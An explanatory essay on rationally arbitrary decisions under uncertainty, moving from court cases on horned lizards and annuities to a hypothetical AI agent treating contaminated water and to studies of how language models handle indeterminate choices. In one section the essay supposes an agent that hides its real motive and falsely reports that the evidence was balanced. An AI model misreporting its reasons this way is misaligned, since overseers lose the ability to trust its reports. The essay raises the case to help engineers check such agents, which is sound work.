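# When an AI system may rationally act without reasons it can state

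## Reasons, uncertainty and arbitrary choice

In decision theory, a choice is arbitrary when the chooser has no reason to take one option rather than another. Sometimes a person has to act even though nothing they know favours any of the options, so they can only choose arbitrarily. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2017), in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, argues that such a choice can still be rational, because there may be good reason to choose some option even when there is no reason to choose a particular one. AI agents, which take actions such as buying, scheduling or running software as well as answering questions, can face the same situation. Their designers have to prepare them for it, and someone may later have to judge what they did.

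### A lizard nobody could count

One of Vermeule's examples concerns the flat-tailed horned lizard, which lives in the western Sonoran Desert. In 1993 the US Secretary of the Interior proposed to list it as a threatened species. The Endangered Species Act gives the Secretary twelve months to turn such a proposal into a final decision, which must rest solely on the best scientific and commercial data available. The Secretary missed the deadline, conservation groups sued, and a court ordered a decision within sixty days. In 1997 the Secretary withdrew the proposal. After more lawsuits, the Secretary withdrew it again in 2003 and 2006.

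When the 2006 withdrawal reached the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, nobody knew how many lizards there were. Biologists used to estimate the number by counting droppings, but both sides accepted that this method had been discredited. A newer method, in which surveyors mark the lizards they catch and count how many they catch again, had only begun to give results. The Secretary cited one such study, which found no large decline between 2003 and 2005 in two parts of the range. Its author urged caution about the estimates because the data were sparse. An estimated 59% of the remaining habitat lay in Mexico, for which the Secretary had no population figures. From this the Secretary concluded that viable populations persisted across most of the animal's range.

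In *Tucson Herpetological Society v. Salazar*, Judge Tashima (2009) wrote for the majority that a lack of evidence that the lizards were declining was not evidence that they were holding on. The court sent the matter back for another decision. Judge John Noonan dissented from that order, which he described as telling the Secretary to "Guess again." He wrote, "It's anybody's guess whether the lizards are multiplying or declining," and said that in a guessing contest one might defer to "the government umpire".

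### Two orders of reasons

Vermeule sides with Noonan, and explains why by distinguishing two kinds of reason. A first-order reason justifies one choice over the others available to the official. A second-order reason justifies making some choice from that set, and an official can have one without having any first-order reason. The Secretary had a very strong second-order reason, because the law required a ruling. But on Vermeule's account, the Secretary had no first-order reason to rule either that the lizards were doing well or that they were not.

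One of Vermeule's footnotes contains a cleaner illustration. Justice Stephen Breyer once imagined an administrator who has to decide which side of the road everyone will drive on, and who later explains that one side seemed as good as the other, so they flipped a coin. The reason for having a rule is overwhelming, but it doesn't favor either side.

Reasons for using a particular method of choosing are also second-order, as long as they favour no option. Vermeule suggests that the Secretary might as well have tossed a coin over the lizards, because a coin keeps unconscious favouritism and ideology out of the guess. This is a reason to use the coin that doesn't favour either ruling.

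A decision can be arbitrary at the first order and rational at the second. Vermeule calls such a decision rationally arbitrary. He distinguishes this from the legal sense in which American courts strike down agency decisions as "arbitrary". He argues that a decision with valid second-order reasons should not count as arbitrary in the legal sense merely because first-order reasons have run out. He calls insisting on more "a kind of pathological hyperrationalism". Insisting on more cannot improve the decision and can only push the official to write down a justification that nobody has grounds to believe.

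Vermeule argues that caution did not give the Secretary a first-order reason to protect the animal when in doubt, because caution can support either decision. Failing to list a species in real danger is a mistake, but so is listing one that is doing fine, and an official might think either mistake is the worse one. This argument holds only where the law lets the official weigh the two mistakes. A legislature can instead order agencies in advance to assume the worst, and Vermeule accepts that some statutes do.

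The real case was also messier than Vermeule's version of it. He stipulates that the uncertainty is genuine, that the agency has gathered all the information worth gathering, and that the officials act in good faith, and he reduces the question to whether the number of lizards is high or low. The record in Tashima's opinion contained more evidence than that. Of four independent experts whom the government consulted for the 2003 decision, two favoured listing, one opposed it and one gave no firm view. The lizard had lost about 23% of its historical range, and even Noonan found it plausible, though not shown to be probable, that less land meant fewer lizards. On the other side, the Secretary had some support for saying that the lost land had no special genetic importance. There were therefore first-order reasons on both sides, though they may have been too weak to settle anything.

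The majority objected to the Secretary's use of ambiguous studies as positive evidence that the lizards were persisting, and to making that supposed evidence the main ground for the decision. It did not fault the Secretary for guessing. Tashima allowed that the Secretary might not have to list the lizards merely because there was no conclusive evidence that they persisted, and the majority let stand the government's reading of off-road vehicle studies that pointed both ways. Had the Secretary written "we cannot tell, the law requires a ruling, and here is how we arrived at one", the court would have faced a different case, though it might have rejected that decision too. Vermeule therefore criticizes a ruling the court did not quite make. His general thesis still stands, but the lizards are a less perfect example of it.

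Vermeule calls the ignorance in this case brute uncertainty, meaning that the facts exist but the cost of learning them is too high for now. Surveys later supplied some of those facts. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule To List the Flat-Tailed Horned Lizard as Threatened* (2011) ended this round of the dispute with a fourth refusal to list, this time with survey evidence. The lizards were still hard to find, since they match the soil and lie motionless when anyone comes near. Even so, surveyors found them in at least 80% of the protected areas they searched, excluding one year of limited effort at one site, and a set of 53 plots visited every year from 2006 to 2009 showed no decline. The agency warned that these results covered only the places surveyed, but they were still a much better basis for a decision than a guess.

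### Risk and genuine uncertainty

Someone who doesn't know what will happen may still have reasons to choose one option over another. A roulette player can't predict where the ball will land but can calculate the expected loss on each bet exactly. The Secretary faced a different problem, because nobody could say how likely it was that the lizards were dying out.

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), introduced the standard names for the two conditions, "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. The difference mattered to Knight because it affects how a business can handle losses. A firm that knows the chance of each loss can spread its losses over many ventures and account for them as a fixed cost, but without those chances it has no figure to enter.

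John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, drew much the same distinction and gave examples. In his sense, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is only moderately so. The prospect of a European war is uncertain, and so are the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead. "We simply do not know," he wrote of these. He added that people have to act anyway, and that they manage by behaving as if they had properly calculated the advantages, each multiplied by its probability.

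Keynes's words "slightly" and "moderately" suggest that uncertainty comes in degrees. The economist Sheila Dow (2019) reads him this way in *Risk and uncertainty*, with measurable risk as the special case. Evidence may fail to support any single probability and still rule some out. Genuine uncertainty therefore means that the evidence supports no particular probabilities for the outcomes, but it need not mean total ignorance.

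Some decision theorists deny that the category is useful. A strict Bayesian holds that a rational person has a probability for everything and revises it as evidence comes in. A Bayesian would therefore tell the Secretary to settle on a probability that the lizards were declining and calculate from there. Vermeule believes that the starting probabilities are unwarranted on many regulatory questions, but he says his thesis does not depend on this and invites Bayesians to translate it into their own terms. The translation seems to move the arbitrary step to the starting probability rather than remove it. A Secretary who starts from 0.5 can give the calculation as a reason for the ruling, but has no answer to a colleague who would have started from 0.3. The Bayesian can reply that 0.5 is how confident the Secretary is, and that nobody selected it. That gives the ruling a reason of sorts, but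 someone else with the same evidence has no cause to share it, which is a serious drawback when the Secretary must defend the decision to other people.

### Picking and choosing

In their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing", the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser use "picking" for taking an option without a reason to prefer it, as happens when a person's preferences are symmetrical. They reserve "choosing" for cases in which a difference in preferences decides the matter. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, says the paper deeply influenced his work on public policy, and thinks it sometimes makes sense for government officials to pick.

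Ullmann-Margalit gives the simplest case in *Opting*, a later essay mostly about life-changing decisions. Someone offers you one candy from a bowl of candies that look identical, and you would rather have one than none. That preference is a second-order reason, but you have no reason to take one candy rather than another. Leibniz thought no choice was possible in cases of such complete indifference, since a choice must have "some reason or principle". He was right if "choice" means choosing for a reason, but people still take a candy in this situation.

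For Ullmann-Margalit, a case is one of picking when the reasons balance, however much depends on the result. Yemima Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, retells an example from the 1977 paper. You face two doors that look the same, and you win a treasure if you open the right one. Although the choice matters a great deal, it is rational to open a door at random. The same paper defends picking a can of pickles from a shelf of similar cans, where you lose nothing whichever you take, and picking a hotel without comparing them all, where reasons are available but you decide they are not worth the time.

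The lizard ruling is more like the two doors than the pickles, because a lot could depend on getting it right. It is harder than the doors in one respect, because its two possibilities, "many lizards" and "few lizards", aren't symmetric. You can give each of two indistinguishable doors a probability of one half, because you know the same things about both. Calling "many lizards" and "few lizards" equally likely would be another guess.

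### The water case

A simpler fictional example has the same structure. A water utility uses an AI agent to run its treatment plant. One evening the plant's instruments detect a contaminant that nobody has studied. The agent must choose that night whether to treat all the water, treat it partially, wait, or blend it with water from another source. The value of each option depends on whether the contaminant is harmful. The numbers are net benefits (benefits minus costs) in a common unit.

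| Option | If the contaminant is harmful | If it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 50 | 50 |
| Partial treatment | 30 | 75 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Blend with other water | 40 | 45 |

The utility has asked its experts how likely the contaminant is to be harmful. They defend every probability from 0.2 to 0.8, and none has evidence that rules out the others' figures.

With a single agreed probability *p* of harm, the agent could calculate each option's expected benefit as *p* times the number in the "harmful" column plus (1 − *p*) times the number in the "harmless" column. At *p* = 0.2, waiting comes to 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 100 = 80, and treating comes to 50. At *p* = 0.8, waiting comes to 20 and treating is still 50. An agent that knew the probability was 0.2 would face a risk in Knight's sense and have a first-order reason to prefer waiting. If it knew the probability was 0.8, it would have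 a first-order reason to prefer treating. But the agent has only the whole range, which excludes extreme probabilities and leaves the ranking of these two options open.

The agent cannot avoid the choice by declining to make it, because doing nothing is the same as waiting and has the same consequences. This gives the second-order reason its force here, whereas in the Secretary's case the force came from a statute.

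The agent's position is also unlike that of someone looking into a bowl of identical candies. It knows how its options differ, and it can name a point in favour of more than one of them. Treating gives 50 whatever the contaminant turns out to be. Waiting gives the best result on the table if the contaminant is harmless. Each of these is a consideration, but a first-order reason in Vermeule's sense has to justify an option against its rivals, and considerations on several sides may never add up to that. (The same gap can open when every probability is known, if the options serve values that nobody can rank against each other.)

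### Three situations that look alike

Suppose the agent treats the water, and the next morning an engineer at the utility asks why. The agent gives no reason that the engineer can check. This could have come about in at least three different ways.

**No first-order reason exists.** The agent chose an option although the evidence favoured none. To answer truthfully, it would explain that doing nothing was also a choice, that nothing known favoured treating over the alternatives, and how it selected the option.

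**A reason exists, but the agent cannot put it into words.** An agent trained on years of plant data might respond to a pattern in the readings that correlates with harmful contaminants, yet be unable to describe the pattern. Experienced human operators have hunches of this kind. Peter Stone's *The Concept of Picking* (2011) distinguishes acting on a hunch from picking. The distinction is important for the engineer because a good hunch, unlike a pick, is evidence about the water.

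**A reason exists, and the agent withholds or misreports it.** The agent's instructions may include a line that favours the company selling the treatment chemicals, or its training may have rewarded it for avoiding blame, and nobody gets blamed for treating the water. But it tells the engineer that the evidence was evenly balanced. Vermeule discusses the human version as pretext, in which officials may plead uncertainty to hide political favouritism, ideology or laziness.

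An articulable reason is one that the chooser can state so that someone else can check it. An agent with a wordless hunch has a first-order reason but not an articulable one. An agent whose evidence is exhausted has neither. The phrase "it had no reason it could give" fits both agents, so an engineer can't learn from it whether the agent had a first-order reason, which is what the engineer most needs to know.

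Misreporting can also go the other way. Vermeule notes that an agency may describe a guess as a calculated risk to give it "a false patina of scientific determinacy". Tashima's majority found something close to this in the lizard ruling, where the Secretary offered a reason the studies could not support. Such misreporting need not be dishonest. Vermeule observes that officials may sincerely believe they have good first-order reasons when equally good arguments support the opposite choice.

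A response that suits one of these histories can do harm in another. A strict rule that an AI agent must never act without stating a first-order reason may help its overseer expose a hidden motive. But when no reason favors either option, the agent can comply only by making one up, and a language model can write a fluent case for treating the water as easily as for leaving it alone. Accepting "the evidence was balanced" whenever an agent reports it lets an agent hide that it is following an instruction nobody else has seen. Checking the agent's past record is a sensible way to find out whether its hunches are any good, but the engineer can't use it to judge an arbitrary pick, which had no more merit than the alternative.

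This problem is worse when the same software makes the choice in many places. According to Stone, when reasons fail to single out an option, the agent falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. When a person reaches for a candy, that cause hardly matters. But the same software may run a great many treatment plants. If the order in which the options are listed tips it towards treating, it will do so at every plant, resulting in a policy on contaminants that nobody adopted.

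The engineer cannot find out which of the three histories is true by asking the agent, because an agent that misreports its reasons will do so here too. But the engineer can start checking whether the known evidence favours any option with only the table and the experts' range. A hunch or a concealed motive is harder to check because it is a fact about the agent rather than about the options and the evidence.

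## Testing whether reasons have run out

The engineer should begin with the check that assumes least.

### Removing dominated options

One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Blending yields 40 if the contaminant is harmful and 45 if it is harmless, while treating yields 50 in either case. The agent can therefore rule out blending without estimating how likely the contaminant is to be harmful. If the agent had blended the water, the engineer would have had a first-order objection, that treating it was better whether or not the contaminant was harmful.

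No similar argument rules out any of the other options. If the contaminant is harmful, treating is better than partial treatment, and waiting is the worst option. If it is harmless, partial treatment is better than treating, and waiting is the best option. But passing this check shows little about whether an option is a good one. If every expert put the probability of harm at 0.99, still no option would dominate waiting, although its expected benefit would be 1, compared with 50 for treating. The check also relies on a complete table. If blending saved chemicals that the plant needed the following week, and nobody had entered that benefit, the agent would discard blending without considering this advantage.

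### Finding the admissible options

The next check is whether an option is admissible, meaning that it is best on at least one defensible set of probabilities. (The same test works for sets of values, when people dispute what matters rather than what will happen.) If the probability of harm is *p*, the expected benefit is 50 for treating, 75 − 45*p* for partial treatment, and 100 − 100*p* for waiting.

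| Probability of harm | Wait | Partial treatment | Treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 66 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 52.5 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 39 | 50 |

Waiting is best when *p* is below about 0.45, partial treatment is best between about 0.45 and 0.56, and treating is best above about 0.56. The experts' range runs from 0.2 to 0.8, so all three options are admissible.

This check can rule out options that the previous one does not. Suppose treating yielded 55 in both columns. Treating would not dominate partial treatment, because partial treatment would still do better if the contaminant were harmless. But partial treatment would never be the best option, because waiting would be better if the probability of harm were below about 0.45, and treating would be better if it were higher.

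The result depends on the range of probabilities the experts defend. If they had defended only probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8, treating would have been best across the whole range, and the agent would have had a first-order reason to treat. Whoever decides which experts count can therefore make reasons appear to have run out by including one eccentric, or make it seem that the agent still has a reason by excluding a serious dissenter.

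### Trying a small improvement

Several admissible options might be tied, in which case any minor advantage, such as a discount on chemicals, is enough to decide between them. Philosophers check for ties with the small-improvement test, which Kangyu Wang describes in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025). Suppose you have no preference between A and B, and A+ is slightly better than A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would have to be better than B. So if you still don't prefer A+ to B, A and B were not equally good.

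Wang's example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home with his elderly mother. If the student learned that he would be slightly more useful to the Free French than he had thought, he would be just as torn as before.

In the water case, if the engineer adds 1 point to treating, it is worth 51 in both columns. Treating then becomes best at about 0.53 instead of 0.56, but no option is eliminated. By contrast, when two suppliers offer the same treatment on the same terms, both are worth 50 whatever happens, and if one improves its offer by 1 point, it dominates the other.

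The test is informative only if the improvement is small. About 5 extra points for treating would rule out partial treatment, and more than 30 would also rule out waiting. The engineer may find these figures more useful than a pass or fail, because they measure how strong a further reason would have to be to settle the choice.

Passing the test rules out a tie but doesn't show why the options pass. The water options pass because nobody knows the probability of harm. The student's options might pass even if he knew exactly what each would lead to. Wang calls only cases like the student's incommensurable, meaning that neither option is better and they are not equally good, and he distinguishes these cases from ignorance. He notes that a minority of philosophers attribute all such cases to ignorance. The distinction matters in practice because a laboratory result could settle what to do about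 the water but wouldn't help the student.

### Swapping the options

A reviewer may have only the reasons the chooser gave. For courts in this position, Vermeule offers a rule of thumb he calls mirror-image reversibility. A court about to reject a choice of A over B should consider whether it would have had to reject a choice of B over A on the same ground. If so, perhaps the court would have accepted no available choice.

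His example comes from a dispute about fixed indexed annuities, contracts in which an insurance company guarantees the buyer a minimum and pays a return tied to a stock index. In January 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that moved these contracts from state insurance law to federal securities law. A statute required the SEC to consider whether the rule would promote efficiency, competition and capital formation. The SEC argued that the rule would help competition by making the law clear, since firms that had stayed out of the market because the law was unclear might now enter it.

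In *American Equity Investment Life Insurance Company v. SEC* (2010), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument. The court observed that any rule would have made the law clearer, and that the SEC could have achieved similar clarity by declining outright to regulate these annuities. The court vacated the rule, and the SEC withdrew it.

Vermeule supposes that a decision either way would have helped competition, and that nobody could tell which would have helped more. The court's objection would then have defeated the opposite rule too. By insisting on it, the court prolonged the legal confusion, which in his account was the worst outcome available.

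The opinion supports a less sympathetic reading of the SEC's position. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the SEC had reasonably classed the annuities as something other than insurance, because buyers bore risk much as investors do. So the SEC did have a first-order reason for its rule, and only its argument about clarity was reversible. The court also faulted the SEC for never finding out how much price transparency and disclosure state law already provided. This complaint shows a limit of the mirror-image test. The SEC would have failed on the same ground if it had made the opposite decision without looking into state law, but it had neglected to look for reasons rather than run out of them. A reversible objection is a sign of exhausted reasons only when the missing evidence is out of reach or not worth gathering.

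The test works the same way on an AI agent's log. If the agent logs "something had to be done tonight" as its reason for treating the water, the engineer could object that this would have justified partial treatment equally well, so the logged reason was second-order. If the agent had blended the water, the engineer would have objected that treating is better whatever the contaminant turns out to be. Nobody could make the equivalent objection to choosing treating over blending.

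### Expert disagreement and a plain statement

Vermeule offers courts two further signs. One is persistent disagreement among experts. The US Department of Energy wanted to build a laboratory for dangerous pathogens at Lawrence Livermore, alongside a nuclear weapons research facility. It estimated the harm from an escape with an army model designed for accidents and natural disasters, and its opponents' experts replied that the model did not fit a terrorist attack. Vermeule takes a dispute like this as some evidence that expertise has reached its limit, though he calls it "hardly a watertight inference". Experts also disagree because some have missed a study or want to please a client. In the water case, the experts' disagreement already produced the range, so the engineer should not count it again as evidence that reasons have run out.

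The other sign is a clear statement. A court can ask an agency to declare that it faced a choice of this kind. The declaration may be false, but Vermeule thinks agencies would hesitate to lie to courts they must face again, in case the lie came out later. This protection is weaker with an AI agent. The company that built the agent has a reputation to lose, but it isn't obvious that the agent does, and the threat of exposure works only if somebody can check. The statement is still useful, because an agent that has recorded that nothing favoured treating cannot easily produce a first-order reason for it when the engineer asks.

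### Why a single score always finds a winner

All these checks assume a range of probabilities or values, but many AI systems reduce that range to a single probability or value before they start. As a result, systems built to find the best option cannot recognise when the options are incommensurable, which Wang calls the Identification Problem.

His main example is a self-driving car. At every moment the planning software scores the possible paths with a weighted sum of objectives such as safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and the car takes the path with the best score. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and no one claims that the weights express a defensible ethical judgement about risk. Because each path gets a single number, the software can only rank one path above another or treat them as equal.

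Wang is discussing weights on objectives, but a single probability plays the same role in the water table, where it weights the two columns. An agent that assumes *p* = 0.5 scores partial treatment at 52.5 and ranks it first. It scores treating and waiting at 50 each, a tie that one extra point for treating would break. The arithmetic is right, but nobody at the utility knows that partial treatment is best, or that treating and waiting are equally good.

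Some systems instead list every option that cannot be improved on one objective without a loss on another. For donated livers, researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies, plotted those with the best trade-offs between total deaths and fairness across regions, and left policymakers to choose among them. Wang accepts such lists as a way to discard bad options, but they cannot identify which choices among the remaining options are hard. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both appear on such a list if cake were one of the objectives, yet choosing between them would not be hard. The list could also include two bundles of fruit that a shopper values exactly equally, which is not a hard choice either.

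Wang argues that an even split in a system's output probabilities, such as 50% for each of two actions, can come from a tie or from ignorance just as well as from incommensurable options.

### A panel that must agree

As a remedy, Wang proposes putting several scoring models inside one agent, each with slightly different weights, and requiring unanimity. He takes the idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when preferring either one is permissible. They compare a torn person to someone with a jury in their head.

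Wang's example is a choice between holidays in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. He gives no numbers, so suppose Lisbon scores 8 for affordability and 4 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 4 and 8. Three scoring models give architecture a weight of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, and put the rest on affordability. The last column shows Lisbon after a small price cut raises its affordability to 8.5.

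| Weight on architecture | Lisbon | Barcelona | Lisbon after the price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.25 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

An agent with only the middle model would score Lisbon and Barcelona equally, and the price cut would put Lisbon ahead. The panel's three models disagree both before and after the price cut, because the third still scores Barcelona higher. The panel therefore passes the small-improvement test, which no single score can do. Its models can also agree. If Barcelona became so expensive that its affordability fell to 1, its scores would be 3.8, 4.5 and 5.2, and all three models would score Lisbon higher.

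The panel can detect only the conflicts that its designers build into it. With weights of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4, it would vote unanimously for Lisbon over the same alternative, and the agent would not register the choice as hard. The panel also cannot distinguish conflict from ignorance. Three models that assumed a probability of harm of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would vote for waiting, partial treatment and treating, respectively, and this split would look just like the one over the holiday. Wang stresses that engineers who don't know the right weight assume that one exists, whereas his panel is for cases where several weights are equally correct. But that difference lies in why the designers chose the weights, which the votes don't reveal. Wang offers the panel as a concept, leaves its feasibility to others, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single score.

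### Do language models notice?

Wang doubts that his argument applies directly to language models. He says that a model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona has no money to save and no holiday to enjoy. It plays the part of a decision-maker by predicting the next word, and he thinks this is also true of language models that act as agents. Language models can write that a choice is hard, but he knows of no study showing that one distinguishes incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones, and he doubts that any study of choices alone could show it.

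Some evidence counts against the idea that language models merely act out choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. The models had stable preferences, such as for shorter tasks when the work was tedious, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. This doesn't establish that anything inside a model weighs objectives. But a model whose choices fit one consistent ranking behaves much like a system with a single score, so the Identification Problem may affect the most capable models more, even if they were not designed as optimisers.

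Researchers can more easily test whether models notice that nothing settles a question. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. Suppose someone ranks four items from *a* (best) to *d* (worst). That ranking doesn't settle whether they would rather have *a* and *d* together or *b* and *c*. On almost every question of this type, all four models chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that bundle held 1 item and the other held 20. They seldom mentioned that this preference was an assumption.

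Giving models the option to answer "not enough information" helped on some tasks. On questions about incomplete rankings, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro better at spotting the unanswerable ones, but it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give that answer to questions that could be settled. Without that option, GPT-5.2 tended to stop searching too early and declare two items incomparable when the stated preferences did rank them. Stronger models have come out since, but these results show that an agent can wrongly say that reasons have run out without intending to deceive.

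Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, found the same reluctance in moral dilemmas. They asked people and older models which of two patients should receive a kidney, and allowed them to flip a coin instead. People took the coin fairly often and the models hardly ever did. Rewording the way out as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" changed little. Four open models became more willing to be indecisive after the researchers trained them on 3,960 human decisions, but mostly in the wrong places. More than 60% of their indecisive answers came where the human had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the human had not. (Human hesitation is only a rough guide to whether reasons have run out, since people also hesitate when they are tired or squeamish.)

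A better experiment would separate the kinds of indecision. *Mind the Gap* (2026) partly does this by letting models answer a moral dilemma with "Equal" or "Depends" instead of picking an action. But "Depends" covers both a model that needs more context and one that cannot decide. A tester could repeat each dilemma with one of the actions slightly improved. If a model then reliably took the improved action, it would have been treating the two as tied. Wang's claim that choices alone can't reveal the difference therefore seems too strong for ties. It holds up better for ignorance, because a model that needs more context and one that cannot decide could both keep answering "Depends".

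Language models may already contain something like Wang's panel. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open models repeatedly compare items in pairs. The choices were often circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and random noise around a single ranking could not account for this. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. On dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, Chawla and colleagues interpret the separate rankings as rival systems of value. But they found the same pattern on questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third by population in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. That disagreement doesn't reflect a hard choice, since anyone can look up Denver's population. So when a model's rankings conflict over treating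 the water, the cause may be conflicting considerations or ordinary confusion.

The water utility does not have to rely on the agent to notice any of this. Removing dominated options, finding the admissible ones and trying a small improvement take a few lines of arithmetic, which the engineers can write once and run on every table the agent fills in. They should write the program themselves, because when Hosseini and colleagues let models answer the unsettled bundle questions by writing code, the models built their unstated assumption into the code and got every answer wrong. The engineers should also check the agent's entries. If the agent enters 0.5 where the experts gave a range from 0.2 to 0.8, the program will recommend partial treatment and report no difficulty.

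## Deciding when to stop gathering information

Given the experts' full range, the engineers' program reports that waiting, partial treatment and treating are all still admissible. The agent may not have to pick one yet, because it might be able to learn more about the contaminant. Vermeule starts from the economists' standard rule, which is to keep gathering information until the expected benefit of the next piece is less than its cost.

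### What a test is worth

Suppose a laboratory can find out within minutes, and without error, whether the contaminant is harmful. If it is, the agent will treat the water and get a benefit of 50. If it isn't, the agent will wait and get 100. If *p* is the probability that the contaminant is harmful, the expected benefit with the test is 50*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 100 − 50*p*. The test is worth the difference between this and the expected benefit of the best option without it.

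| Probability of harm | Best option without the test | Expected benefit without it | Expected benefit with it | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Wait | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| 5/11 (about 0.45) | Wait or partial treatment | 54.5 | 77.3 | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | Partial treatment | 52.5 | 75 | 22.5 |
| 0.8 | Treat | 50 | 60 | 10 |

When the probability *p* that the contaminant is harmful is below about 0.45, the agent would wait if it had no test. The test gains it 50 points whenever the contaminant is harmful, so the test's value is 50*p*. Above about 0.56, the agent would otherwise treat, and the test gains it 50 points whenever the contaminant is harmless, so the value is 50(1 − *p*). Between these probabilities, the agent would otherwise choose partial treatment, and the value is 25 − 5*p*. The value is highest, at 22.7 points, where waiting and partial treatment are equally good.

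The test is worth buying at every probability the experts defend if it costs less than 10, and at none of them if it costs more than 22.7. If it costs 15, it is worth buying only if the probability of harm is between 0.3 and 0.7. An expert who thinks the probability is 0.5 would buy it and one who thinks it is 0.2 would not, so the agent has no first-order reason either to buy the test or to stop investigating.

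Real tests make mistakes, which lowers these values and makes them depend much more on the starting probability. A test that is right four times in five is worth about 12.7 at the peak but only 0.8 at either end of the range. Information has no value for the decision if it cannot change what the agent does. For example, a test that is right three times in five is worth nothing at *p* = 0.2, because a bad result would raise the probability of harm only to about 0.27 and the agent would still wait.

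### Decisions that are hard to undo

If you lose nothing by reversing a decision, you can act now and correct any mistake when better information arrives. If you would lose a lot, waiting has an additional benefit, which economists call option value. Vermeule notes that this benefit grows with how much you would lose by reversing the decision.

In the water case, waiting may leave the agent with fewer choices later than treating the water would. Suppose a free and perfect laboratory result will arrive the next morning, and the benefits in the original table build up evenly over ten days. The agent can stop or change a treatment after one day. But it can't recall untreated water from the pipes, so if it waits, it must accept the resulting 0 or 100.

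Treating for one day and then following the laboratory result yields 50 if the contaminant is harmful and 5 + 90 = 95 if it is harmless. At *p* = 0.2 the expected benefit is 86, compared with 80 for waiting, and the advantage grows as *p* rises, so waiting is no longer admissible. The agent still has no first-order reason to prefer treating to partial treatment on the first day, but only a tenth as much now depends on that choice.

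### Investigating how much to investigate

To apply the standard rule, you need to estimate what more information would be worth, and that estimate takes information too. In 1964, the economist Sidney Winter made this point about companies. A company trying to buy the most profitable amount of information must first learn what that amount is, and it may pay too much to find out. An agent that can't decide whether to pay 15 for the test could pay another expert to narrow the range of probabilities. Whether the expert is worth paying depends on how likely the expert is to narrow the range, which the agent could also investigate, and so on without end.

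Vermeule, drawing on the social theorist Jon Elster, concludes that any stopping point is arbitrary within the bounds of the uncertainty. Elster quotes the economist Leif Johansen, who compares the problem to picking mushrooms in a big forest. The pickers can explore for a while, but eventually they have to stop exploring and start picking. They can't check whether a better patch lies a little further on, because checking would defeat the purpose of the hike.

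The regress is not always a serious problem. Vermeule accepts that a shopper in a mall has a clear idea of what one more store is likely to offer. In the water case, the test is worth at least 10 points on every probability in the experts' range, so an agent that simply buys it for 15 wastes at most 5. It would be foolish to spend more than 5 on deciding whether to buy. The regress is harder to escape when nobody can defend even a range, which Vermeule thinks is common in counterterrorism, nuclear waste and the less understood parts of ecology.

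### How far courts make agencies look

Vermeule thinks an agency should sometimes gather information despite the regress. If the mushroom pickers could buy a map of the best patches for a penny, they should buy it. You might object that they can't know what the map is worth until they have read it. He replies that they may know enough about the mapmaker's record to trust the map.

Vermeule finds such a map in a 2001 case about Glacier Bay in Alaska. The Ninth Circuit held that the National Park Service could not let in more cruise ships without preparing a full environmental impact statement, the detailed study that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires for projects with significant effects. Vermeule agrees with the result, because the record showed that cheap studies could dispel the uncertainty. But he rejects the court's general principle that an agency must prepare a full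 statement whenever more data may resolve uncertainty, since that is always possible.

In 2011 the same court ruled on Yellowstone's grizzly bears, which had been on the threatened list since 1975. The Fish and Wildlife Service wanted to take them off the list. Parasites and disease threatened whitebark pine, an important food for the bears, and more grizzlies tended to die when there was less of it. The Service answered that grizzlies adapt their diet easily and that other populations had flourished after losing the pine. It admitted it could not predict how fast the trees would decline or how the bears would respond.

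The court wanted to know why this uncertainty favoured removing the bears now instead of studying them further. "Otherwise we might as well be deferring to a coin flip," it wrote. Vermeule thinks the court was asking for a reason that may not have existed. The Service had to stop studying at some point, and no particular point was better than another.

This defence works only if, as Vermeule assumes, no further study was worth doing. The court's question was also more reasonable than he allows. Even if the Service couldn't tell what another study would find, it might have known how hard it would be to restore protection later. By Vermeule's own account of option value, that difficulty would have been relevant to whether to wait.

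The US Supreme Court has since moved closer to Vermeule's position, at least for environmental reviews. The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile rail line in the Uinta Basin, but the D.C. Circuit held that the Board should have looked further into the effects of related projects upstream and downstream. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 in May 2025 (Environmental Law Reporter, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). It held that courts should defer to an agency's choices about the "depth and breadth of its inquiry" if those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness" (quoted in Farella Braun + Martel, *Reason Rules in Seven County SCOTUS Decision*).

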